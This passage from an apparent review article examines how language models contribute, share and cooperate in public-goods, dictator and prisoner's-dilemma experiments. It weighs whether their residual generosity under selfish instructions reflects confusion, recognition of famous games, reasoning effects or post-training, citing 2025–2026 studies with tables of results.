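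### Three players and three multipliers

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) combined a payoff goal with a persona. Groups of three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large played ten rounds in English or Vietnamese and knew the number of rounds in advance. Each round, a player contributed either 10 units or nothing.

Every player's prompt included the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your personal payoff" and a selfish or cooperative personality. The models therefore made all their contributions under an instruction to maximize their own payoff, even when they had the cooperative personality, which conflicted with that goal.

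With the selfish persona, almost nothing remained in either language:

| Model | Selfish players' contribution rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 2% |
| Mistral Large | About 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |

Huynh and colleagues suggest that Claude's 2 percent contribution rate comes from training that partly counteracts the selfish prompt. Such a low rate is weak evidence for that explanation, because three players make 30 decisions in a game and 2 percent is only about 0.6 contributions. Selfish players' choices differed mostly in the first round and then quickly converged, so the few contributions may have been early attempts to start cooperation. Selfish players probably contributed almost nothing in the last round.

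Contributions generally rose with the multiplier. Contributing 10 units costs a player 6.33 units when the multiplier is 1.1 and 0.33 units when it is 2.9. A selfish player in a single round would contribute nothing in either case, but a repeated game gives two possible reasons for the increase. At 2.9, generosity costs less, and contributing to encourage the others to cooperate is also more likely to be profitable, since the matching needed from them drops from 93 percent to 3 percent.

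Across multipliers and languages, contribution rates began at roughly 40 to 60 percent and collapsed by the final rounds. They usually began higher and fell more gradually in English than in Vietnamese. With the cooperative persona, which conflicted with the instruction to maximize one's own payoff, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. When the persona was also selfish, the language of the prompt made almost no difference.

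### How the game's name and visible contributions change default giving

Contributions can also change a lot when the prompt doesn't mention the player's motives. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini players $20 each in a one-shot, four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6. The setup they describe includes no payoff goal, so all of these results show what the players contribute by default.

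Some players read that the game was called the "Teamwork Game", and others read that it was called the "Taxation Game". In an earlier experiment, people contributed 60 percent under the first name and 40 percent under the second. The difference was larger for the models, which contributed more than people did in the Teamwork Game and less in the Taxation Game.

In another test, players read a few short phrases before the game. They contributed about 65 percent after phrases such as "we are family" and 30 percent after others that included "I want to profit". The prompt only said that the player had read the selfish-sounding phrases and didn't tell it to adopt the motive, so these contributions still count as default giving, though this is a borderline case.

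Letting the other players see the models' choices also raised contributions, from about 35 percent to 60 percent. Across many human experiments, visibility raised contributions by an average of only 6 percentage points.

The players contributed one after another, so making contributions visible changed their incentives as well as who could see them. In the visible version, later players could learn what earlier ones had contributed. The first player might then contribute to encourage the other three, so even a one-shot contribution could be strategic. The hidden version is therefore a cleaner measure of generosity, and in it the models contributed less than the half that people typically contribute.

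In these simulations, a different name or a visible audience shifted default giving by about 20 to 45 percentage points. An experimenter who changed either one while adding a selfish instruction could easily confuse the two effects.

### Decline over rounds

People usually start by contributing about half of their endowment and then contribute less. In the Swiss data that Teo uses, four players with 20 tokens each reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. At that rate, a player who started by contributing 10 tokens would contribute about 2 by the tenth round.

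Teo ran the same game with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The prompts framed the game neutrally, cooperatively or competitively. The framing made no significant difference on average, so the results are best read as the models' default behavior. At every size, average contributions rose slightly, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

The models didn't contribute less in the final round either. Even when the prompt announced that round, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the temperatures tested. It did respond to the kind of game, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. Teo contrasts the steady final-round contributions with *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a benchmark of 25 models in which cooperation collapsed in the last round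 of finite games.

In Sreedhar and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini players' contributions fell from 75 to 55 percent of the endowment over five rounds of the Teamwork Game and rose from 30 to 45 percent in the Taxation Game. Contributing about half of the endowment in the last round is high by human standards, but these players were not instructed to be selfish.

Models told to maximize their own payoff did not all change their contributions in the same way over time. GPT-3.5 contributed more as Huang and colleagues' game went on, whereas selfish GPT-4o contributed less over time against Sonnet 4. In Huynh and colleagues' game, selfish players' contributions were so low after the first round that they could hardly fall further. A human-like decline is not a reliable sign of human-like motives, because a purely selfish player who contributes early and stops at the end would also produce one.

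A model can also defect in the last round regardless of how the game has gone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested recent models in the collective-risk dilemma, a related game in which a group must put enough into a pool to reach a target. One model skipped its last contribution in 93 percent of cases, equally often whether or not the group still needed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped contributing mostly when the group had already reached the target. Only Haiku's behavior suggests that the model took into account whether another contribution would make a difference.

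### One-shot tests of newer models

Players have no strategic reason to contribute when there is only one round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a one-shot public-goods game with three players. Each player either kept or contributed one unit, and each contributed unit returned half a unit to every player. All six models tested always kept their unit, regardless of size or whether they used extended reasoning. They also always defected in three other social dilemmas.

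Tewolde and colleagues describe models "instructed with selfish goals", so the result is best read as giving under instruction, with no generosity left over. It would be evidence that the instruction removed generosity only if the same models contributed without the instruction.

The same experiments support the strategic explanation for contributions in longer games, because models that contribute nothing in a one-shot game can evidently cooperate when doing so raises their own payoff. Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules so that cooperation could benefit a selfish player, for example by repeating the game or letting the players sign contracts about payments. Cooperation rose, and the models cited their own payoffs as at least part of the reason for most of their decisions.

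Another one-shot experiment is harder to interpret because the experimenters assigned each model a public promise before it chose how much to contribute. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the goal of maximizing their final payout. Each model could contribute 0 to 5 tokens in the public-goods game. A model that had "promised" 3 tokens and contributed 3 might have been keeping its word rather than sharing.

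Across six games, the models broke their promises, meaning they departed from the announcement they were assigned, in 56.6 percent of cases. This figure does not measure how much they contributed. Shi and colleagues took the most common of five answers as a model's decision, so a model that contributed nothing in three runs and 3 tokens in the other two would be recorded as contributing zero.

No published experiment appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 in a one-shot public-goods game both with and without a selfish instruction. Such a test would need only Long and Teplica's neutral and selfish prompts, a single round, and a partner that the prompt doesn't describe as a copy of the model.

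## Whether the remaining generosity is a mistake: comprehension, recognition and reasoning

A model that shares after a selfish instruction may have no preference for sharing. It may misread the payoffs and treat contributing as profitable. It may recognize a famous experiment and repeat what people did in it. Or it may give the most familiar answer without working out what a selfish player would choose. All three look like generosity in the data, but they predict different reactions to a selfish instruction.

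### What each mistake predicts

A model that misreads the game and believes contributing is profitable should contribute just as much, or more, when the prompt tells it to maximize its payoff. It should also contribute when nobody benefits. GPT-3.5 behaved this way in Huang and colleagues' public-goods game, where it gave similar amounts even when contributions returned nothing to anyone.

The effect of recognizing the game is harder to determine, because the literature contains two well-known answers, what people do and what a self-interested player would do. A model with no instruction could repeat either. After a selfish instruction, the self-interested answer is the obvious one, so recognition should usually make a model follow the instruction more closely. Recognition would explain the remaining generosity only if the model still repeated the human answer, for example by giving 28 percent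 because that is the human average.

If a model hasn't worked out the problem, giving it room to reason should move its choices toward the self-interest prediction. The effect should be clearest under a selfish instruction, which gives the reasoning a definite goal.

| Why the model shares | Effect of a selfish instruction | What should change its choice |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads the payoffs | Little or none | A clearer description of the payoffs |
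| It recognizes the game | Depends on which known answer it repeats | A disguise |
| It answers without working the problem out | Partial | Room to reason |
| It prefers to share | Depends on the strength of the preference | Removing whoever benefits |

### Kindness or confusion

Experimental economists had the same problem with human subjects. In a public-goods game, the selfish choice is the lowest possible contribution, so any error looks like generosity. Someone who picked a contribution at random would give half the endowment on average, about what people contribute in a single round.

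James Andreoni separated the two causes in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* (1995). He paid one group of players by rank, with the most cash going to whoever earned the most in the game. The total cash was fixed, so contributing could not make the group richer and could only hurt the contributor's own rank. Andreoni attributed the contributions that remained to confusion. A second group saw the same rankings but received ordinary pay, and he attributed the difference between the groups to kindness. On average, about three-quarters of the players cooperated, and roughly half of those were confused about the incentives.

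In a later experiment, Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban (2002) told participants that computers would play the other roles, with contributions fixed in advance. Nobody else could gain from a contribution, yet participants still contributed about half as much as with human partners. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016) found that people who match others' contributions also tend to match a computer's, so some apparent conditional cooperation may be misunderstanding.

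Confusion explains less in the dictator game, which is simpler. People who had correctly identified the most profitable choice still gave away about 31 percent, as the first section described.

A computer partner would be a poor control for a language model, because the model may treat it as another AI agent worth helping. The most generous model in Johnson and Obradovich's experiment shared more with AI agents than with the human experimenter. A better control would be a prompt stating that the other contributions are fixed numbers and that nobody receives the other players' shares of the pool. If a model with a selfish instruction contributes 6 tokens when people benefit and 5 when nobody does, only about 1 of the 6 tokens is generosity.

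Another check is to reverse the incentives. With four players and a multiplier of 6, each contributed token returns 1.5 tokens to its contributor, so a selfish player contributes everything. A model that contributes half its endowment under both this multiplier and the usual 1.6 probably hasn't understood the payoffs.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, ran a check of this kind. They used the harmony game, in which each of two players earns more by cooperating whatever the other does. They compared it with a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more in any single round by defecting. The partners were scripted and varied in reputation, strategy and facial expression. The design as they describe it includes no selfish instruction, so the results are best read as default behavior.

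A model that misreads a game can look selfish as well as generous. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only about 60 percent of the time in the harmony game, where cooperating earned them money. They cooperated almost as often in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cost them money, with averages between 43 and 57 percent. GPT-4o explained one of its mistakes by citing its partner's competitive reputation and concluding that defecting was safer.

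The newer models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, are reasoning models, which can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They cooperated in every harmony game but only 52 to 57 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, so they clearly distinguished between the two.

Misreading is therefore a serious possibility for models from 2024, which supply much of the evidence in the earlier sections, but the risk depends on the game. In simple dictator games, GPT-4o picked the selfish option almost every time when Horton and colleagues told it that it only cared about its own payoff.

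### Disguising the dictator game

Cook and colleagues used prompt masking to reduce the influence of what models know about famous experiments. Masking rewrites a game as a different-looking problem with the same payoffs. In one version, a currency trader can offer a position to an institutional buyer at a discount p. The trader receives a fraction 1 − p of the market value if the buyer accepts, and the full market value if the buyer refuses. Any discount is a gift, so the most profitable choice is p = 0, as in their dictator game.

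Both Llama 4 models and Gemma 3 chose a discount of zero. OLMo 2, which offers about half in the plain dictator game, chose an average discount of no more than about 11 percent.

The explanations that models gave in the plain game suggest one reason. Phi 4 justified offering 40 percent by citing "insights in game theory where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", and described the offer as "maximizing my share". It seems to have confused the game with the ultimatum game, which is where that finding comes from. In Cook and colleagues' game, a refusal costs the dictator nothing. If this explanation is accurate, a selfish instruction might not have lowered the offer, because the offer was already meant to maximize Phi 4's share.

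Gemma 3 made the same mistake but offered almost nothing. It wrote, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", although it didn't need the recipient to accept. An offer of zero can therefore also come from a misreading. This mistake is easy to make in Cook and colleagues' version because the recipient still accepts or refuses.

### Player or adviser

Cook and colleagues also varied the model's role. One prompt describes Player A and Player B and then tells the model, "You are Player A." Another gives the same rules but asks the model to help Player A decide. The table shows approximate offers, calculated from their regressions, for prompts that don't ask for an explanation.

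| Model | Offer as adviser | Offer as Player A |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% |

Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout gave almost nothing under one prompt and almost half under the other. Neither misunderstanding the rules nor recognizing the game can easily explain this difference, because the rules were the same and equally recognizable in both prompts. These models also found the most profitable answer when they acted as advisers.

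However, besides changing the role, the full adviser prompt adds a reminder, absent from the player prompt, that Player A's objective is "to get the highest possible number of points." (The main text of the paper also shows a shorter adviser question without the reminder.) The low offers may therefore come from giving advice, from the stated goal or from both. If the stated goal caused them, Mistral Small 3.1 and Scout shared by default but stopped when the prompt made the objective clear.

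The reminder also lets the adviser column serve as a rough test of whether a model follows a selfish goal, although the payoff belongs to Player A and not to the model. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 advised Player A, whose only stated aim was to earn points, to give away more than half of the pot. Confusion with the ultimatum game could explain this advice, since offering half would be sensible there.

A tendency to please the user doesn't explain the pattern well either. A third version of the prompt makes the user the recipient by saying that the pot "must be divided between us". Mistral Small 3.1 offered the user 16 percent, much less than the 44 percent it gave an anonymous Player B.

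### Recognition or the other person?

The currency prompt ends by asking what the trader should choose, which makes the model an adviser again, so its results should be compared with the adviser column above. Both Llama 4 models already recommended giving almost nothing in that column, so their zero discounts are weak evidence about the effect of the disguise. OLMo 2 is better evidence because its offer fell from 53 percent to 11 percent or less, even though it was an adviser in both cases.

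But besides hiding a famous game, the disguise replaced a person with an institution and had the model work for a trader. OLMo 2 may have stopped sharing because it no longer recognized the experiment, because nobody in particular would benefit, or because traders are supposed to make money, not give discounts for no reason.

In another of Cook and colleagues' disguised games, the other party is still a person. The user has returned from Japan with leftover yen and can exchange it at full value. A best friend or an acquaintance wants to buy the yen, and the user asks what discount to offer. The scenario does not resemble a laboratory game, yet Phi 4 recommended a discount of about 53 percent and OLMo 2 about 39 percent. Disguising the game was not enough to make these two models selfish, so the absence of a person in the currency trade probably explains part of OLMo 2's change there. The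 Llama 4 models recommended no discount here either, so the presence of a friend made no difference.

The discounts offered to best friends and acquaintances also differed by only about 2 percentage points or less in each of the five models with published estimates. People tend to give less to those they are less close to, so these discounts don't resemble ordinary human kindness. OLMo 2's discount fell to about 17 percent when the prompt asked it to explain its answer, which suggests that part of the original discount came from answering too quickly.

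A disguise can even increase giving. Gemma 3 offered nothing in the plain dictator game, but it gave a figure of 12 to 13 percent in two versions about a landlord who can lower a tenant's rent. A new story brings its own customs, and landlords do sometimes lower the rent to keep a good tenant. (One of the two prompts asks what the landlord will probably do, so its answer is a prediction rather than a recommendation.)

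To separate the effect of recognizing the game from the effect of another person benefiting, an experimenter would need four versions: a familiar and a disguised game, each with and without someone who benefits. Cook and colleagues never told the model to pursue only its own payoff in their disguised prompts, so the results concern default behavior. It remains unknown whether a disguise would change how much models give after a selfish instruction.

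### Reasoning and cooperation across six games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether reasoning reduces generosity. They took the idea from a debated finding that people who decide quickly in public-goods games contribute more. In their prompts, they described the payoffs and added that everything else, including "preferable strategies", was uncertain. They gave the models no selfish goal, so all of their results show default behavior.

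In the first experiment, GPT-4o played a one-shot public-goods game. Each of four players had 100 points and either kept them all or contributed them all, and each contributed point returned half a point to every player. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of 100 runs. When the prompt made it list 15 reasoning steps first, the rate fell to 33 percent. Most of the drop had already happened at five or six steps.

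In another condition, GPT-4o answered and was then told, "Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut its contribution rate by 57.7 percent. The request may have implied that the first answer was wrong, and because GPT-4o started at 96 percent, almost any change of answer would have lowered the rate. Asking it to reconsider a decision to keep the points would show whether the request moves it toward self-interest or just makes it switch answers.

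Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, running each game 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player either keeps 100 points or gives them all to the partner, who receives double.

| Model | Average dictator gift | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
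| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version gave less in every game, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it uses the same model with extended thinking on and off. The other pairs consist of different models, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. Claude's cooperation also fell by far the least among the models that started out cooperative. DeepSeek-V3 defected in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning.

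Li and Shirado also ran three games in which a model could pay to punish unfairness, which a purely selfish player in a single game would never do. In the ultimatum game, the model named the lowest offer it would accept. In the second-party game, it could give up 6 points to remove 30 from a partner who had failed to return its generosity. In the third-party game, it could do the same to someone who had taken points from another player.

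| Model | Lowest acceptable offer | Punishes own partner | Punishes on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 8% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 22% | 79% | 100% |

Reasoning moved the OpenAI and Google models toward self-interest here too, though only slightly in the ultimatum game. But it moved DeepSeek and Claude further from the self-interest prediction when they decided which offers to accept. DeepSeek-R1's minimum acceptable offer was more than twice DeepSeek-V3's, and Claude's also rose with extended thinking.

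### Free-riding with a choice of institutions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a more complicated public-goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player joined one of two groups, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. Both pools had a multiplier of 1.6.

In one of the groups, members could also reward and punish one another. Each member received 20 extra tokens for this purpose. Spending one token either gave another member one token or took three away from them.

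The prompts gave no explicit goal, so contributions again reflected default behavior. However, the prompt for choosing a group included the instruction "Reason deeply about the best strategy", which may have implied that the models should try to win.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributes 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
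| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the human experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3 tokens. All of the reasoning models, shown in the lower half of the table, contributed less than the others on average. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The results for o3-mini at high reasoning and for o1-preview each come from a single run, so neither is precise.

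These contributions don't measure generosity alone, because players could reward or punish one another afterward. If all seven players join the group with sanctions, contributing 20 tokens costs a player a net 15.4 tokens or so. A player who expected to lose 18 tokens to punishment for contributing nothing would be better off contributing. The return also depends on how many players join a group. A player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each token contributed, so contributing everything is the selfish choice.

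Some of the explanations suggest confusion. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it contributed 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". A larger pool returns more to each member, but a contributor in a full group gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. Llama also wrote that contributing might earn it rewards, which would be a sound selfish reason. Both explanations describe the contribution as self-interested, so an instruction to maximize its payoff might have changed little. By contrast, o1-mini correctly wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff in the group without sanctions.

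### Correcting an error or giving the textbook answer?

Reasoning may be correcting a mistake. GPT-4o would then contribute because it hasn't calculated that keeping its points earns more, and stop once it does the calculation. Reasoning may instead make a model more likely to recall the textbook solution to a well-known dilemma. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' analysis, models whose cooperation declined justified their choices with the game-theoretic equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than models whose cooperation grew.

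The dictator results fit neither reading well. Keeping everything is the easiest selfish choice to calculate and the textbook solution, yet the reasoning models still gave away 28 to 42 percent. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public-goods game, so it was clearly able to put its own payoff first. Its gifts in the dictator game are therefore unlikely to be an arithmetic error.

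The spread of those gifts suggests that the models reached their averages in different ways. o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of runs. Its mean of 42 percent and standard deviation of 18.3 points are exactly what would result if it gave half in all the others. DeepSeek-R1's standard deviation was only 4.2 points, so it gave close to 28 percent nearly every time. That is almost exactly the human average, although few people give that amount. Its lowest acceptable ultimatum offer, 22 percent, is also close to the human threshold of about 23 percent estimated earlier. R1 may have been reproducing what it had learned about average human behavior, but two matching numbers are weak evidence, and a moderate preference for fairness could also produce them.

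Calling default cooperation an error is also misleading. When the prompt states no goal, a model can give weight to the group's earnings, and contributing is then correct. Reasoning may change what the model treats as its goal. In one of Li and Shirado's runs, GPT-4o broke the decision into five steps, the last of which was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt contained no such instruction.

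Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found something similar in choices that affect nobody else. When the task had no explicit goal, models with reasoning switched on tended to choose the gamble or sure payment with the highest expected value. Gambles are textbook material too, so this doesn't rule out recall, but it suggests that reasoning moves models toward higher payoffs in general, not only in famous cooperation games. The effect had limits, since a small Qwen3 model with reasoning on still asked for less money to sell an object than it would pay to buy one.

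Acting selfishly in each round can also leave a player with fewer points over the whole game. Li and Shirado had groups of four play the public-goods game for ten rounds without announcing its length. Groups of only o1 earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. A player who only wants points may do better by contributing early, as in other repeated public-goods games. In this game, contributing 100 points increases the player's own total if it leads the other three to contribute more than 100 extra points between them in later rounds.

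If reasoning mainly supplies a selfish goal, it should matter less when the prompt already gives one. The few experiments with selfish instructions roughly support this. All the models in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot public-goods game contributed nothing, with or without extended reasoning, and GPT-4o followed Horton and colleagues' selfish instruction. The exception is the older GPT-3.5, which contributed less when Huang and colleagues asked it to think step by step, probably because the reasoning corrected part of its misunderstanding.

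### Evidence from 2026

Studies from 2026 do not support the claim that reasoning generally makes models selfish by default. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* included two models, each with and without thinking. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 and 40 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without thinking and 26.5 percent with it.

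Immediate answers are not reliably generous either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models could see and had them answer without reasoning. In the public-goods game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in practically every round, however much history it saw. Llama 4 Scout always cooperated when it saw no history, but cooperated about 70 percent of the time when it saw 80 rounds. In a trust game with no history, Scout cooperated 10 percent of the time. The study changed memory and reasoning rather than the models' motives, so these figures are best read as default behavior.

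*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which models could help others at no loss to themselves, and analyzed the private reasoning the models wrote before acting. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, and both o3 and GPT-5-mini wrote about trading although the task involved no market. This looks more like a competitive script than the correction of an error. GPT-4.1-mini almost never wrote about withholding help but did badly because it was less competent, which the results alone would not have distinguished from a refusal to help.

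The strongest evidence against the idea that cooperation is a mistake comes from the last round of de Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning models knew how many rounds remained, and all had passed the harmony-game check. Against a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected in the final round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Defecting would have earned Claude more, and its partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 cooperated if its partner had a good reputation. If the partner did not, Gemini 3 cooperated more often when the partner's facial expressions were friendly.

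The 25-model benchmark found the same split between developers. In its ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in how well they coordinated with others or reasoned several steps ahead, so poor strategic ability can't explain most of the variation in cooperation. The benchmark's design included prompts that assigned goals, but these were never run at scale, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have kept cooperating after a selfish instruction.

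## What training and internal representations contribute

A common explanation for the remaining generosity is that training models to be helpful and agreeable makes them share even when the prompt tells them not to. People who rate answers may prefer considerate ones, so post-training could reward fairness in conversation, and the habit could carry over to games. Yadav and colleagues suggested something similar for their greedy proposers, as did Huynh and colleagues for Claude's rare contributions. Neither group compared a model before and after the training it suggested as the cause.

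### A direct test

A direct test needs to compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with its post-trained version, having each play with and without a selfish instruction. If the explanation is right, the post-trained version should give more than the base model under the selfish instruction.

Post-training could raise a model's default giving without making it more generous under selfish instructions, because the same training also teaches it to follow instructions. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model described earlier gave 46 percent by default and 22 percent as a "selfish" dictator. Suppose its base version gave 30 percent by default and 28 percent under the selfish prompt, because it mostly ignored the word "selfish". Post-training would then have raised default giving by 16 percentage points but lowered giving under the selfish prompt by 6.

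Base models are also hard to test because they continue a text and don't reliably answer questions. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) had base models choose between options such as accepting and rejecting an offer. The models put about 90 percent of their probability on valid choices when the prompt ended with the start of a structured answer, but less than 10 percent when the ending was looser.

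Nobody appears to have published all four measurements for a dictator, ultimatum or public-goods game. The closest experiment gives models a goal of earning points and compares them before and after post-training.

### Seven model families before and after post-training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven families of small open models: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and a version then trained further on human or AI preferences or other rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played seven games with one another for 200 rounds.

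The prompts for these repeated games described a 99 percent chance of another round and a goal of maximizing long-run points. If the models took this to mean their own points, they made all their contributions under a selfish instruction. The experiment has no version that removes only the goal, so it can't show how much the goal affected contributions.

In the public-goods game, three or five players each kept or contributed one unit. When players could see up to 40 past rounds, the base models contributed 58 percent of the time on average, the fine-tuned models 38 percent and the fully trained models 37 percent. In a game where players could pay to benefit the others, the average cooperation rates were 54 percent for the base models, 14 percent for the fine-tuned models and 10 percent for the fully trained models. These averages are the opposite of what the agreeableness explanation predicts.

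However, contribution rates in the public-goods game differ widely between families, which the average doesn't show. The table gives each family's contribution rate, averaged over four values of the marginal per-capita return from 0.4 to 0.8.

| Model family | Base | After example answers | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
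| Llama/Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |

Three families account for the whole decline. Their base models contributed at least 98 percent of the time at every return tested. In each of the other four families, the fully trained model contributed more than the base model (on average, 47 percent versus 28 percent).

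A model that contributes almost every time, whether it gets back 40 or 80 percent of its contribution, is probably not responding to the payoffs. It may favor one of the answer labels. SmolLM2's base model also chose the cooperative action more than 99 percent of the time in two other games. For such a family, the drop after post-training may mean that the model started responding to the game rather than that it became less generous.

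Contributing can also be selfish here, because the game is likely to continue and the partners can respond. A separate test by Liu and colleagues provides better evidence. They showed models a record of past play and asked for a single decision. In one prompt, they told the models that this was the last round. In the other, they gave a 99 percent chance of another round and the goal of maximizing long-run points.

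Averaged over all checkpoints, models contributed 74 percent of the time under the last-round prompt and 73 percent under the continuing prompt. A selfish player would contribute nothing in the last round but might well contribute if the game continued. In the fully trained models, the continuing prompt lowered contributions by 4 points, but the effect varied so much between model families that it could easily be chance. The two prompts don't isolate a selfish instruction, because they differ in both the goal and whether the game continues. Many of the last-round contributions may also be mistakes, since the models have only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

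One result does fit the agreeableness explanation. In one-shot public-goods games, the models with preference or reward training contributed 9 percentage points more than the fine-tuned models from the same families, but the difference disappeared in the repeated game.

The content of the training may matter more than whether a model has had any. Contributions fell to 4 percent for DeepSeekMath, whose last training stage rewards correct solutions to mathematics problems, and rose to 89 percent for Zephyr, a chat model trained on preferences between answers. But Tülu was also trained on such preferences and its contributions fell, so the contrast is only suggestive.

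Training models to follow instructions did not reliably reduce cooperation either. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven training stages and found that a late stage meant to improve instruction following raised its average cooperation in both single decisions and repeated play.

### Predicting people and sharing with them

Two other studies from 2026 also compare base and post-trained models, but they measure how well the models predict people's decisions. Shapira and colleagues collected about 10,000 human decisions from repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. They correlated the probability that each model assigned to each choice with what people had done. Base models predicted the decisions better than post-trained models in 213 of 235 comparisons.

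The result reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games with two players and two options, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also predicted better in the first round of the bargaining games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions toward how people ought to behave, which makes them more accurate when people do behave that way and less accurate when they bluff or retaliate.

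The post-trained models' predictions reflect what people ought to do according to game theory as well as good manners. In the one-shot games, their predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the game-theoretic solution, compared with 0.28 for the base models. In a social dilemma that solution is the selfish choice, so this finding is some evidence against the idea that post-training simply makes models kinder.

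However, a model's accuracy in predicting people's choices doesn't show how generous the model is. It could correctly predict that a stingy person will keep everything and still give away half when it plays for itself. The correlation score also doesn't show whether a model is kinder than people overall. If people accept three bargaining offers 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time, and a model assigns them acceptance probabilities of 40, 70 and 100 percent, the correlation is perfect even though the model is 20 percentage points more accepting of each offer.

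Shapira and colleagues also tried a selfish persona. Base models won 100 of 106 prediction comparisons with it and 101 of 106 without it, so the persona didn't change which kind of model predicted better. These counts don't show whether the models' own choices became more selfish, which we would need to know to measure residual generosity.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a much larger collection of about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. In almost every comparison, the post-trained model assigned people's responses a lower probability than its base version did. The average difference for instruction-tuned models was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but in Alibaba's Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

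A worse fit could mean that a model has become more or less generous. Dictators usually give either nothing or half, so a model that always gives half and one that always keeps everything would both fit them badly. The fit doesn't have to get worse. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on human responses, and it predicted people better than it had before that training, even in tasks it had not trained on.

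### From one word to features inside the model

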